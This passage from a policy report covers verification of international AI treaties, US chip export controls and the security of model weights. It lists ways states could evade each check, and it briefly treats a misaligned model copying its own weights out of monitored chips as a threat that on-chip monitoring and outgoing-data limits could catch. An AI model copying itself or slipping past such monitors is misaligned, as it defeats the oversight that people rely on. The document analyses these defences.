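Every known way of checking workloads has weaknesses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten verification methods and gives an example of how to evade each. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend combining six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, a violator would escape all three one time in eight.

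The layer inside the chip would produce workload certificates, a form of attestation that covers the chip's work as well as its identity. It would operate in four steps:

1. A feature called secure boot prevents the chip from starting with any system software that the parties have not approved.
2. The approved software records which code and data the chip uses and what results it produces.
3. The chip signs the record with its private key.
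4. A trusted program compares the records with the treaty's rules and releases only a verdict, such as "pass" or "fail".

The last step relies on Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties contribute encrypted data to a program that both have inspected, without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, has already used versions of it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

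Certificates could help directly against misalignment. Baker and colleagues suggest that on-chip features or network taps might show that a powerful model remains contained, with its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) readable only on monitored chips and all its uses known. Unlike a location check, this monitoring might reveal a model copying itself to another computer.

The main obstacle is the weak security of today's chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Such flaws often last as long as the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million flawed chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chip developers also have to trade security against speed, and their customers mostly pay for speed.

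### Watching the chips from outside

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them purely for security and add them to chips already in use. A network tap, for instance, copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and analysts check whether it matches the declared work. Taps with access to all the traffic would require redesigning the hardware next to the chips, and any tap is of little use if the traffic is encrypted and the operator keeps the key.

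A related design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared workload, or control which other chips it can communicate with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

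They also describe a simpler restriction on the cables. Chips that train a model together must exchange large volumes of corrections, called gradients, while a finished model sends out only small amounts of text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer customers' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

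The verifier can also repeat some of the declared work. The developer saves intermediate versions of the model during training, and the verifier picks segments of the training run at random, reruns them on trusted chips and checks whether the results roughly match. If the developer had faked 5% of the segments, and rerunning a faked segment always exposed it, the verifier would catch the developer about 95% of the time by checking 60 random segments. But a developer might construct data that passes the test without doing the claimed training, and researchers are still working on ways to detect this.

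Neither government will want to hand its best models to the other for such a test. Baker and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and secures the computers so that it can trust the results. The inspected side controls everything that leaves the building, including people, storage devices and electromagnetic signals, so that only the agreed verdict gets out.

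Repeating declared work cannot reveal work that the developer never declared. Power meters can help, because chips that use more electricity than the declared jobs need may be doing something else as well. The same is true of chips that run the declared jobs suspiciously slowly. The verifier can then use compute accounting, which means adding up the permitted work and checking whether enough capacity remains for a violation.

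A data centre with 20,000 chips has 3.6 million chip-days available in 180 days. If the operator can show that 3 million went to permitted work, the remaining 600,000 are only about a fifth of what a run at the cap would use. But five such data centres would together have 3 million unexplained chip-days, enough for a forbidden run if the developer could split the training between them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres would need monitoring too.

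Measurement errors grow in the same way. A country with a million AI chips has 180 million chip-days in the same period, and a 5% error would leave 9 million of them unexplained, enough for three runs at the cap. Power measurements alone would therefore suit a treaty that aims to catch very large violations. They become less useful as countries acquire more chips and as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer operations.

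### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Some of this work needs no new technology. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately if governments granted access. They also recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make the chips, whereas a data centre can look like any other industrial building and might even be underground or underwater.

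Whistleblowers can help with every part of the problem, including hidden sites. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper lists 1,254. Neither list is likely to include everyone who built and maintained the data centres. A treaty could let these workers see part of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in private and collect a reward for reporting a violation. It could also allow inspectors to interview staff, who might struggle to keep a false story consistent.

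These methods depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A state could give the job to a small, vetted team under constant surveillance. AI may also reduce the number of engineers needed, which would leave fewer potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it, but someone would have to check that nobody had removed this behaviour. Reports from a misaligned AI would also be poor evidence.

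### How soon the tools could be ready

The estimates agree that methods relying on people could start soon and that most technical methods could not:

| Mechanism | What it helps to establish | Readiness | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates | What declared chips computed | Limited versions exist; secure ones may need new chips | Steal a key or exploit a hardware flaw |
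| Network taps and secure processors | Whether chips did the declared work | One design possible in under two years | Encrypt or disguise the traffic |
| Partial re-execution | Whether a declared run really took place | Needs a trusted data centre and better tests | Construct data that passes the test |
| Power measurement | Whether chips did extra work | Needs sensors and better models of normal use | Stay within the margin of error |
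| Inspectors and cameras | How many declared chips exist and where | Available now, given access | Use an undeclared site |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | All of these, and hidden sites | Available now | Use a small, loyal team |

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate assumes rapid progress in algorithms and highly secretive users such as intelligence agencies, both of which make verification harder. The five years start only when the serious effort does. In 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues reported in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that no verification technology was yet mature and that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide were working on it. With so few people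 working on the tools, a government that wants them by 2031 may already be behind schedule.

Fist and colleagues propose an AI Verification Consortium to speed up this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, would lead it with industry. The consortium would decide what it needs to be able to verify and by when, then pay technical teams to build the tools. It would also give researchers access to hardware, since a single rack-scale AI system can cost more than $3 million and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions.

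The best part of the plan is a contest in which teams from companies or national AI institutes would each run real workloads on a small cluster and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. This would test the tools much harder than a demonstration by their inventors, because the teams would have a reason to look for weaknesses. Later the consortium would build a complete data centre whose workloads others could verify, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat its safeguards.

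There would be little reason to regret the plan even if no treaty followed, because secure hardware would also have commercial uses. For example, Baker and colleagues note that verifying how chips are used could replace some blanket export bans, so American companies could sell more chips abroad without giving up the aims of the bans. A weakness of the proposal is that it mentions the American and British institutes as possible contestants but not a Chinese one. A system that only American allies had tested would not satisfy Beijing.

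### Chips and keys the other side does not trust

American location checks will work on only some of the chips that a treaty must cover. Chips made in China will not carry an American mechanism, and many older chips lack the necessary security. Each country would also have trouble trusting the other's hardware. The Chinese company Huawei has developed or announced a version of Confidential Computing, but an American inspector would have little reason to trust a signature from a chip that Huawei designed. Devices outside the chip are more promising, since engineers could fit the same device to chips from either country.

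Who controls the keys is just as important. With secure boot, the company that sells the chip usually decides which software it will accept. Nvidia also runs the cloud service that collects data from its Fleet Intelligence tool. This arrangement may be fine for an export agency dealing with Nvidia's customers, but under a treaty it would make an American company the gatekeeper for Chinese computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could transfer approval to a verifier they both accept, or require several parties to agree before anyone can disable a chip. In another version, the inspected state would issue its own licences to run chips while the verifier watched, so the verifier would know about every licence but could not shut down any chips.

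China has already objected to the idea of tracking chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia sold to Chinese customers under American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the United States for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but over the following weeks Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

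The accusation served China's wish to promote its own chips, and no public evidence shows that the H20 contained a backdoor. Still, the worry is reasonable, and Baker and colleagues themselves warn that monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They recommend that both countries use the same simple, open design, ideally one developed jointly. Each side could take apart a random sample of the devices and physically limit what the rest can transmit.

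Very little of this applies to a tool that one government imposes on the other's suppliers. A location check that starts as a way to keep chips from China may lead Chinese officials to see any similar check as hostile, even one that binds both countries equally. It may also encourage Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, which reduces the number of chips the tool covers. Washington could limit the damage by publishing the design, letting foreign experts attack it, and keeping location reporting separate from any ability to turn chips off.

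### The satellite precedent

States have turned a tool of rivalry into one of verification before. The United States and the Soviet Union built reconnaissance satellites to spy on each other. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Both protected "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered the satellites without naming them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The agreements changed what each country would tolerate, so neither had to redesign its satellites.

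An AI agreement could borrow that idea. States could promise not to disconnect chips from landmark servers, tamper with sensors or hide data centres from view. Satellites could again help by showing large construction projects and power supplies. Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to prepare for this, because governments may want a deal before better tools exist.

An important difference between chip checks and satellites is that a chip check needs the cooperation of the state being checked, which must leave the chip connected and not tamper with it. A satellite stays under its owner's control and passes overhead whether or not the country below approves. Missile silos are also large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while a data centre looks the same from above whatever it is computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that methods needing no cooperation are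 of limited use for verifying rules on computation.

According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The same was true between the world wars, when the most successful limits were on building large warships, which states could verify by espionage. A cap on training resembles the harder cases, in which a state had to give its rival access.

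### Monitoring that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why states keep paying for arms races when both would be better off with a limit. They attribute this partly to fear of cheating. A state can usually prove it is complying by admitting inspectors, but inspectors who can find forbidden weapons can also find the state's weaknesses. A deal must allow enough access to expose cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack, and sometimes no level of access does both.

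They argue that Iraq, one of their cases, obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The obstruction then looked like guilt and contributed to the 2003 war.

Their mathematical model shows how much detection a deal needs. If the state that might cheat stays closed to inspectors, a deal is possible only when:

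δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side represents the temptation to cheat. G is what the state gains if it secretly arms and succeeds, λ is the chance of success in one round, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight the state gives to the future. The left side represents what the state risks losing. S is the value the deal saves for both sides together, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

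With the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.3, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1, the temptation is 1.25, and the deal holds only if τ is at least 0.56. If spies and satellites can detect only 30% of attempts, the deal fails. Inspectors might raise the figure to 70%, but they would also bring home information that would help their own state in a war, and that state might then prefer to break the deal and use the information.

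In this model, an agreement on AI could be harder to sustain than one on missiles. Coe and Vaynman assume that λ is small, because a state usually needs many rounds to build up its weapons and its rival has time to react. A forbidden training run might deliver a large advantage before anyone could respond. If λ rises to 0.5 and the other values stay the same, the temptation becomes 2.15, while the most the state can lose is 1.8, so the deal fails even if detection is certain. The speed of detection therefore matters as much as its accuracy, and a system that uncovers a forbidden run after the model is finished may be too late to deter anyone.

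In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies the argument to a US-China deal on declaring large training runs. He says that besides checking compliance, monitors would learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support military work, and how its leading laboratories organise training. They could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. Improved monitoring may therefore make a deal less likely, because the inspected state has to assume the worst about what its rival will be able to infer.

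Location data are among the less dangerous data to share. An enemy could use them as a target list in a war, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Records of training code and model weights are much more sensitive, since they contain most of what makes a model valuable. Location data are the easiest to exchange, but they reveal the least about whether anyone is breaking a cap.

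Whether the trade-off can be reduced depends partly on the technology. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman judges any new tool by how much it lets a state see without help, whether the inspected side can demonstrably control what it reveals, and whether it makes hiding easier. A sealed program that outputs only "pass" or "fail" would do well on the second criterion. Daley calls this general requirement "filterability" and doubts that anyone has yet shown it can withstand a determined state. Technical filtering also can't prevent intelligence agencies from combining a harmless-looking answer with what they already know.

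Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about arms control for AI. Their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspecting one exposes the other. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance by using separate hardware. This would make it easier to open civilian data centres to inspectors. But if military data centres stayed closed, a state could break the training cap there, and a misaligned model trained by an army would be at least as dangerous as one trained by a company.

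Even with perfect instruments, governments would have to make a political decision about how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year still allowed underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise treat every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is impossible.

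### When shared risk makes a deal possible

All of this assumes that both governments would want an agreement they could trust. Root examines when that might be true in his game-theory model of the US-China race towards AGI. He begins with a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse.

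The cumulative risks that Root then adds could change this result, and a small example with invented numbers shows how. Each cell gives the American payoff and then the Chinese one:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country gains by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Now suppose that sabotage by either side increases the chance of an AI disaster, and that this costs both countries 2 points:

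| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| United States sabotages | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

The United States now does better by cooperating if China cooperates, scoring 3 points instead of 2, but still does better by sabotaging if China sabotages. Each government wants to match the other, so reliable information about the other's behaviour becomes much more valuable. In this second game, verification can help governments that share a fear reach an agreement. In the first game, even with verification, both sides would need a penalty large enough to make cheating unattractive.

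Nobody can say when the two governments might see their situation this way. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that arms control becomes possible when domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, creates uncertainty about a rival. States that had expected to be deceived may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Such openings might not last long enough to develop a secure chip.

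Scientists from rival countries could start testing verification methods before their governments reach an agreement. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is moving too fast for another twenty-year programme, so he proposes short, repeated exercises, which could begin unofficially or in each country separately. American and Chinese engineers could test together whether a device is trustworthy by trying to fake its location, hide a training run on it or extract a secret from it.

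## Chip export controls as a way to gain time

The United States adopted chip export controls to stay ahead of China, but some supporters now also defend them as protection against misaligned AI. They argue that the controls give the leading country more time to make its own models safe before a rival catches up, though a chip ban does not itself make any model safer. Critics reply that nothing obliges the leader to use that time for safety.

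### The argument and its premises

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known advocate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported. Fist and colleagues make a similar case for the Institute for Progress. The full argument has four premises:

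1. Controls slow China down. Anthropic credits them, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' lead in computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.
2. A longer lead gives the leader time for safety work before China can overtake it. Fist and colleagues say so directly. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.
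3. The leader will in fact spend the time on safety. Amodei states this as a condition, writing that developers must use the time wisely.
4. A longer lead gives the United States more leverage in negotiations about AI risks. This premise comes from Fist and colleagues.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors.

### How far behind China is

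Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models fall between seven and nine months:

| Source of the estimate | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research organisation | 7 months on average | Dates of public release |
| Fist and colleagues | About 8 months | Historical trend |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 months | Epoch's figure plus 2 months for models that American companies hold back |
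| Institute for Progress | About 13 months | Computing power alone, if China could not copy American models |

The seven-, nine- and 13-month figures come from *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The article reports that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress expects this to produce a 13-month lead, of which Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months through distillation (training on the answers of American models). The 6.5-month estimate is rough because evidence on distillation is scarce.

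AI abilities tend to improve by similar steps each time developers multiply their computing power by the same factor. If that holds, the 13-month estimate gives a simple formula:

lead in months ≈ 13 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(16)

Export controls account for only part of the 13-month lead, since American companies would probably own more chips even without them. If Chinese laboratories would have a quarter of the American total without controls, the formula gives a lead of 6.5 months, and the controls account for the other 6.5. Nobody knows what the ratio would be without controls, but the example shows why the size of the gap is a poor measure of what they achieve.

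The trend is also hard to interpret. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* says that China has continuously narrowed the gap despite the restrictions. The controls could still be working, because the gap might have closed faster without them.

Fist and colleagues think the United States could extend its lead to more than two years by raising its compute advantage well above 100 to 1, stopping distillation, protecting model weights and making data centres easier to build. The formula gives about 22 months at 100 to 1, so the figure is plausible, but only if nearly everything goes right. Stopping distillation, for example, is difficult. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that copiers harvest by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk adds that hiding a model's reasoning does little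 to protect its coding skills, because customers can still see the code and the actions.

### The November 2026 rule

American and allied factories produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, according to Fist and colleagues, but American companies have only about 10 times as much to use as Chinese companies. They blame the difference on four leaks: approved sales, smuggling, chips that foundries make for possible Chinese front companies, and rented computing power. The White House has said that the developer of Kimi K3, which Fist and colleagues call the best Chinese model, used a cloud service to train it on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

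A 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether renting out a chip counted. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips.

BIS released a rule to close this gap on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. The rule also covers companies from other countries under US arms embargoes. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together and that the rule can also apply to chips already in place. Jones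 Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence and that a company cannot avoid the rule by training a model on a Chinese firm's behalf.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier for a treaty cap, 750 chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips to run modest services, but not enough in one place to train a leading model. They could apparently rent smaller amounts from many unconnected operators, which would help little with a single large training run but could help with other work.

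Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly. Suppliers must also ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. These records could help somewhat against misalignment, because officials would know who controls large blocks of rented computing power, though not what those customers were running.

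The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and had supported a bill to give the agency authority to regulate it. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited the rentals.

### The AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts

Congress may put some of these restrictions into law. Eastland reports that negotiators have agreed to include two more bills in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act.

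For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Its provisions against remote access could also give the November rule a stronger legal basis. The Trump administration has allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, a less powerful chip that is one generation older.

Under the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. The administration would then have to impose controls on foreign companies' sales. According to Fist and colleagues, the bill would extend controls across China to all immersion deep-ultraviolet equipment, which prints fine circuit patterns on silicon. They consider this equipment the most important bottleneck in making AI chips. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing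 restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened the provision so that companies would need American permission instead.

The MATCH Act would probably have the longest-lasting effect of the three measures. A country that loses access to imported chips can try to make its own, but it needs chipmaking machines to do so.

### Whether leaders have spent a lead on caution

American companies have led China by several months for some time, and their behaviour is evidence of what they would do with a longer lead. The evidence is not very encouraging, because they sped up while they were ahead. Amodei himself writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

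ChinaTalk observes that Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their most capable models, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. Some of this delay may be for testing. But a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a late release does not necessarily mean slower development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei set out principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps by Anthropic. He says the company has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and replies that Anthropic does so sometimes but not always. Amodei doesn't say how many months of lead the company gave up, so there is no figure to check.

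As a voluntary experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that if developers did this throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He also estimates that delaying a pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training, by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His estimates have wide margins of error, but even two weeks is a small part of a seven-month lead.

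Export controls don't address competition among American companies. A company that is nine months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, so it can't use the national lead to slow down without losing its own. Amodei's plan therefore includes coordination among companies in democratic countries, which he says would need government support because some forms are legally difficult.

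### A worked example

Suppose an American developer could deploy a dangerously capable model in month 0, and needs three months to test it properly. Its Chinese rival will reach the same level later:

| Lead | What the leader does | Leader deploys | Rival deploys | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Tests for 3 months | Month 3 | Month 9 | 6 months |
| 3 months | Tests for 3 months | Month 3 | Month 3 | None |
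| 9 months | Does not stop | Month 0 | Month 9 | 9 months |
| 3 months | Does not stop | Month 0 | Month 3 | 3 months |

If controls extend the lead from three months to nine, the developer has time to run the tests before its rival catches up. But if it does not stop to run them, its untested model appears in month 0 with or without the controls. In that case, the controls delay the rival's model by six months but do not delay an accident with the leader's model.

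Chip export controls might make a misalignment accident happen sooner. Fist and colleagues argue that chips are scarce, so every chip sold to China is one fewer for American organisations. By the same reasoning, every chip withheld from China can speed up an American developer. Delaying a second untested model still has some benefit, especially if people survive the first failure and learn from it.

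The example may exaggerate how much testing shortens the lead, because a rival that learns from the leader's released models will slow down when the releases stop. If half of the rival's progress depended on them, it would advance only a month and a half during three months of testing, and a nine-month lead would shrink to seven and a half. ChinaTalk relies partly on this effect in arguing that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Better defences against distillation would lengthen the lead but weaken this effect, because a rival that no longer copies the leader has no reason to slow down with it.

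Developers could also use some of their computing power for safety while development continues. If American laboratories moved half of their computing power to safety research, their 16-to-1 advantage would become 8 to 1. By the earlier formula, their lead before any copying would fall from 13 months to a little under 10.

### China's own chips

Controls give Chinese companies a reason to replace American chips with domestic ones, which American location checks don't cover. Broad bans also encourage buyers in other countries to design systems without American parts, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress warns in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 proposal published by rebuilding.tech. NDTV reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government.

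It is less clear that looser controls would reverse this. When Washington offered to sell H200s, Beijing avoided them to develop its own industry. Chinese leaders seem to want self-sufficiency whatever the United States does this year, although earlier restrictions presumably strengthened that wish. Equipment controls limit how quickly China can become self-sufficient, which makes the MATCH Act a better answer than a ban on chips alone. China would then have fewer chips in total, but a larger share of them would be outside any American system, which would complicate verification.

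Burga's proposal would reduce the damage in third countries. Buyers in places with a high risk of smuggling could import 200 advanced chips a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features, such as location verification. He wrote it for the country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has rescinded, but the principle would work under other rules. It would also spread chips that inspectors could later use. Burga would not extend the offer to China, because a state might defeat the security features.

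### Leverage and China's response

China's commerce ministry criticised Amodei's essay within two days. It responded more firmly to the November rule, threatening countermeasures if the two governments could not settle the matter. China also has leverage, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month, and American data centres depend on Chinese components.

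Yet the talks continued. Donald Trump arrived in Shenzhen two days after BIS released the rule, and the Chinese account of the summit said both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Beijing wanted to preserve its relationship with Trump to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". Her view is some evidence that the controls give Washington leverage. But the summit brought no major breakthrough, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a test of a fragile détente. The episode shows that controls need not end talks, though the talks might have gone further without them.

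To use export controls as leverage, Washington must be willing to relax them, but relaxing them shortens the lead that was supposed to provide time. A president would also find it harder to relax controls that Congress had written into law, so the AI Overwatch Act could strengthen the controls while making them less useful in a negotiation.

China's leaders may also distrust the United States' reasons for wanting a lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might respond by moving faster, as in RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing".

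### A public rule for using the lead

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the leader will stop, and a binding commitment would fix this. The commitment would have to state in advance what triggers a delay, how long the delay lasts and who checks it, and cover every leading American developer so that none could gain by ignoring it.

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check the companies' safety practices. Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half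 to five months. A lead of seven to nine months over China would cover these delays even if China did not slow down.

Fist and colleagues are more cautious. They want CAISI to set risk thresholds that would prompt the government to consider moving resources from automated AI research to safety and defence. But they explicitly do not recommend that the government or companies commit to particular guidelines, because they are unsure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. This is a reasonable position on regulation, but it means their case for a longer lead offers no assurance that developers will use that lead to work on safety.

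Congress could review the export controls when the AI Overwatch Act's minimum term of 18 months ends, and make any extension depend on a public report of how developers had used the time. It could also offer to relax some controls if China adopted an equivalent waiting period that outsiders could verify. The commitment to wait would need an exception in case China came close to overtaking the United States, but the exception would have to be strict enough that companies could not invoke it whenever a competitor released a good model.

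How much such a rule could achieve depends on how long alignment takes. Amodei's extra year or two would fit within the two-year lead that Fist and colleagues hope for, but not within today's lead. Lifland believes making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, far longer than any lead now expected. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, and would try to slow China only if Beijing refused.

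## Protecting model weights while letting outside auditors in

A rival that cannot get enough chips to train a leading model could steal one instead. With the model's weights, it could run the model on its own computers, remove the safeguards and avoid most of the cost of training. One theft could therefore erase the lead that export controls are supposed to provide.

Defences against the theft of model weights also hinder a misaligned model that tries to copy itself elsewhere, but the strictest ones exclude the outside researchers who might notice the misalignment.

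### Five levels of security

The usual scale comes from RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and defined five security levels (SLs). Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that its defences should stop:

| Level | Strongest attacker the defences should stop |
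|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' cyber agencies, in routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

A company cannot reach the upper security levels with better software alone. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress, also lists hardware, staff and buildings. A thief can bribe an engineer, tamper with a server before delivery or plant a device in the data centre, so weakness in one area can undo expensive work in the others.

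The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at about SL3. Their defences should stop a criminal gang, but a determined foreign intelligence service could probably get the weights. This is an outside estimate, since companies keep most of their security details secret, but the known lapses are consistent with it. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, but the group apparently did not need a state's resources to do it.

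Work on the highest level, SL5, has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts the US government's general catalogue of security controls to AI data centres. The first version contains 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to arrange. The SL5 Task Force, which produced the standard, is aiming for 2028 or 2029. It wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so, but does not expect them to adopt it immediately.

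That goal suits an uncertain future because a company can prepare the slow parts now and impose the most restrictive rules only when it needs them. The company may also need government help. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, offer voluntary threat detection to AI developers and to data centres that hold their weights.

### A limit on outgoing data

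A company can guard against both spies and misaligned models by restricting how much data leaves the building each second. This can work because model weights are very large, whereas most of what a model legitimately sends out is text, which is small.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each of which takes up two bytes. The weights then occupy 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. The time needed to send them out is:

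time = size of the weights ÷ permitted data rate

At 1 megabyte per second, a full copy takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. At 100 megabytes per second it takes under six hours. A thief may be able to shrink the file first by storing each parameter less precisely, which usually makes the model somewhat worse. At half a byte per parameter the file is four times smaller:

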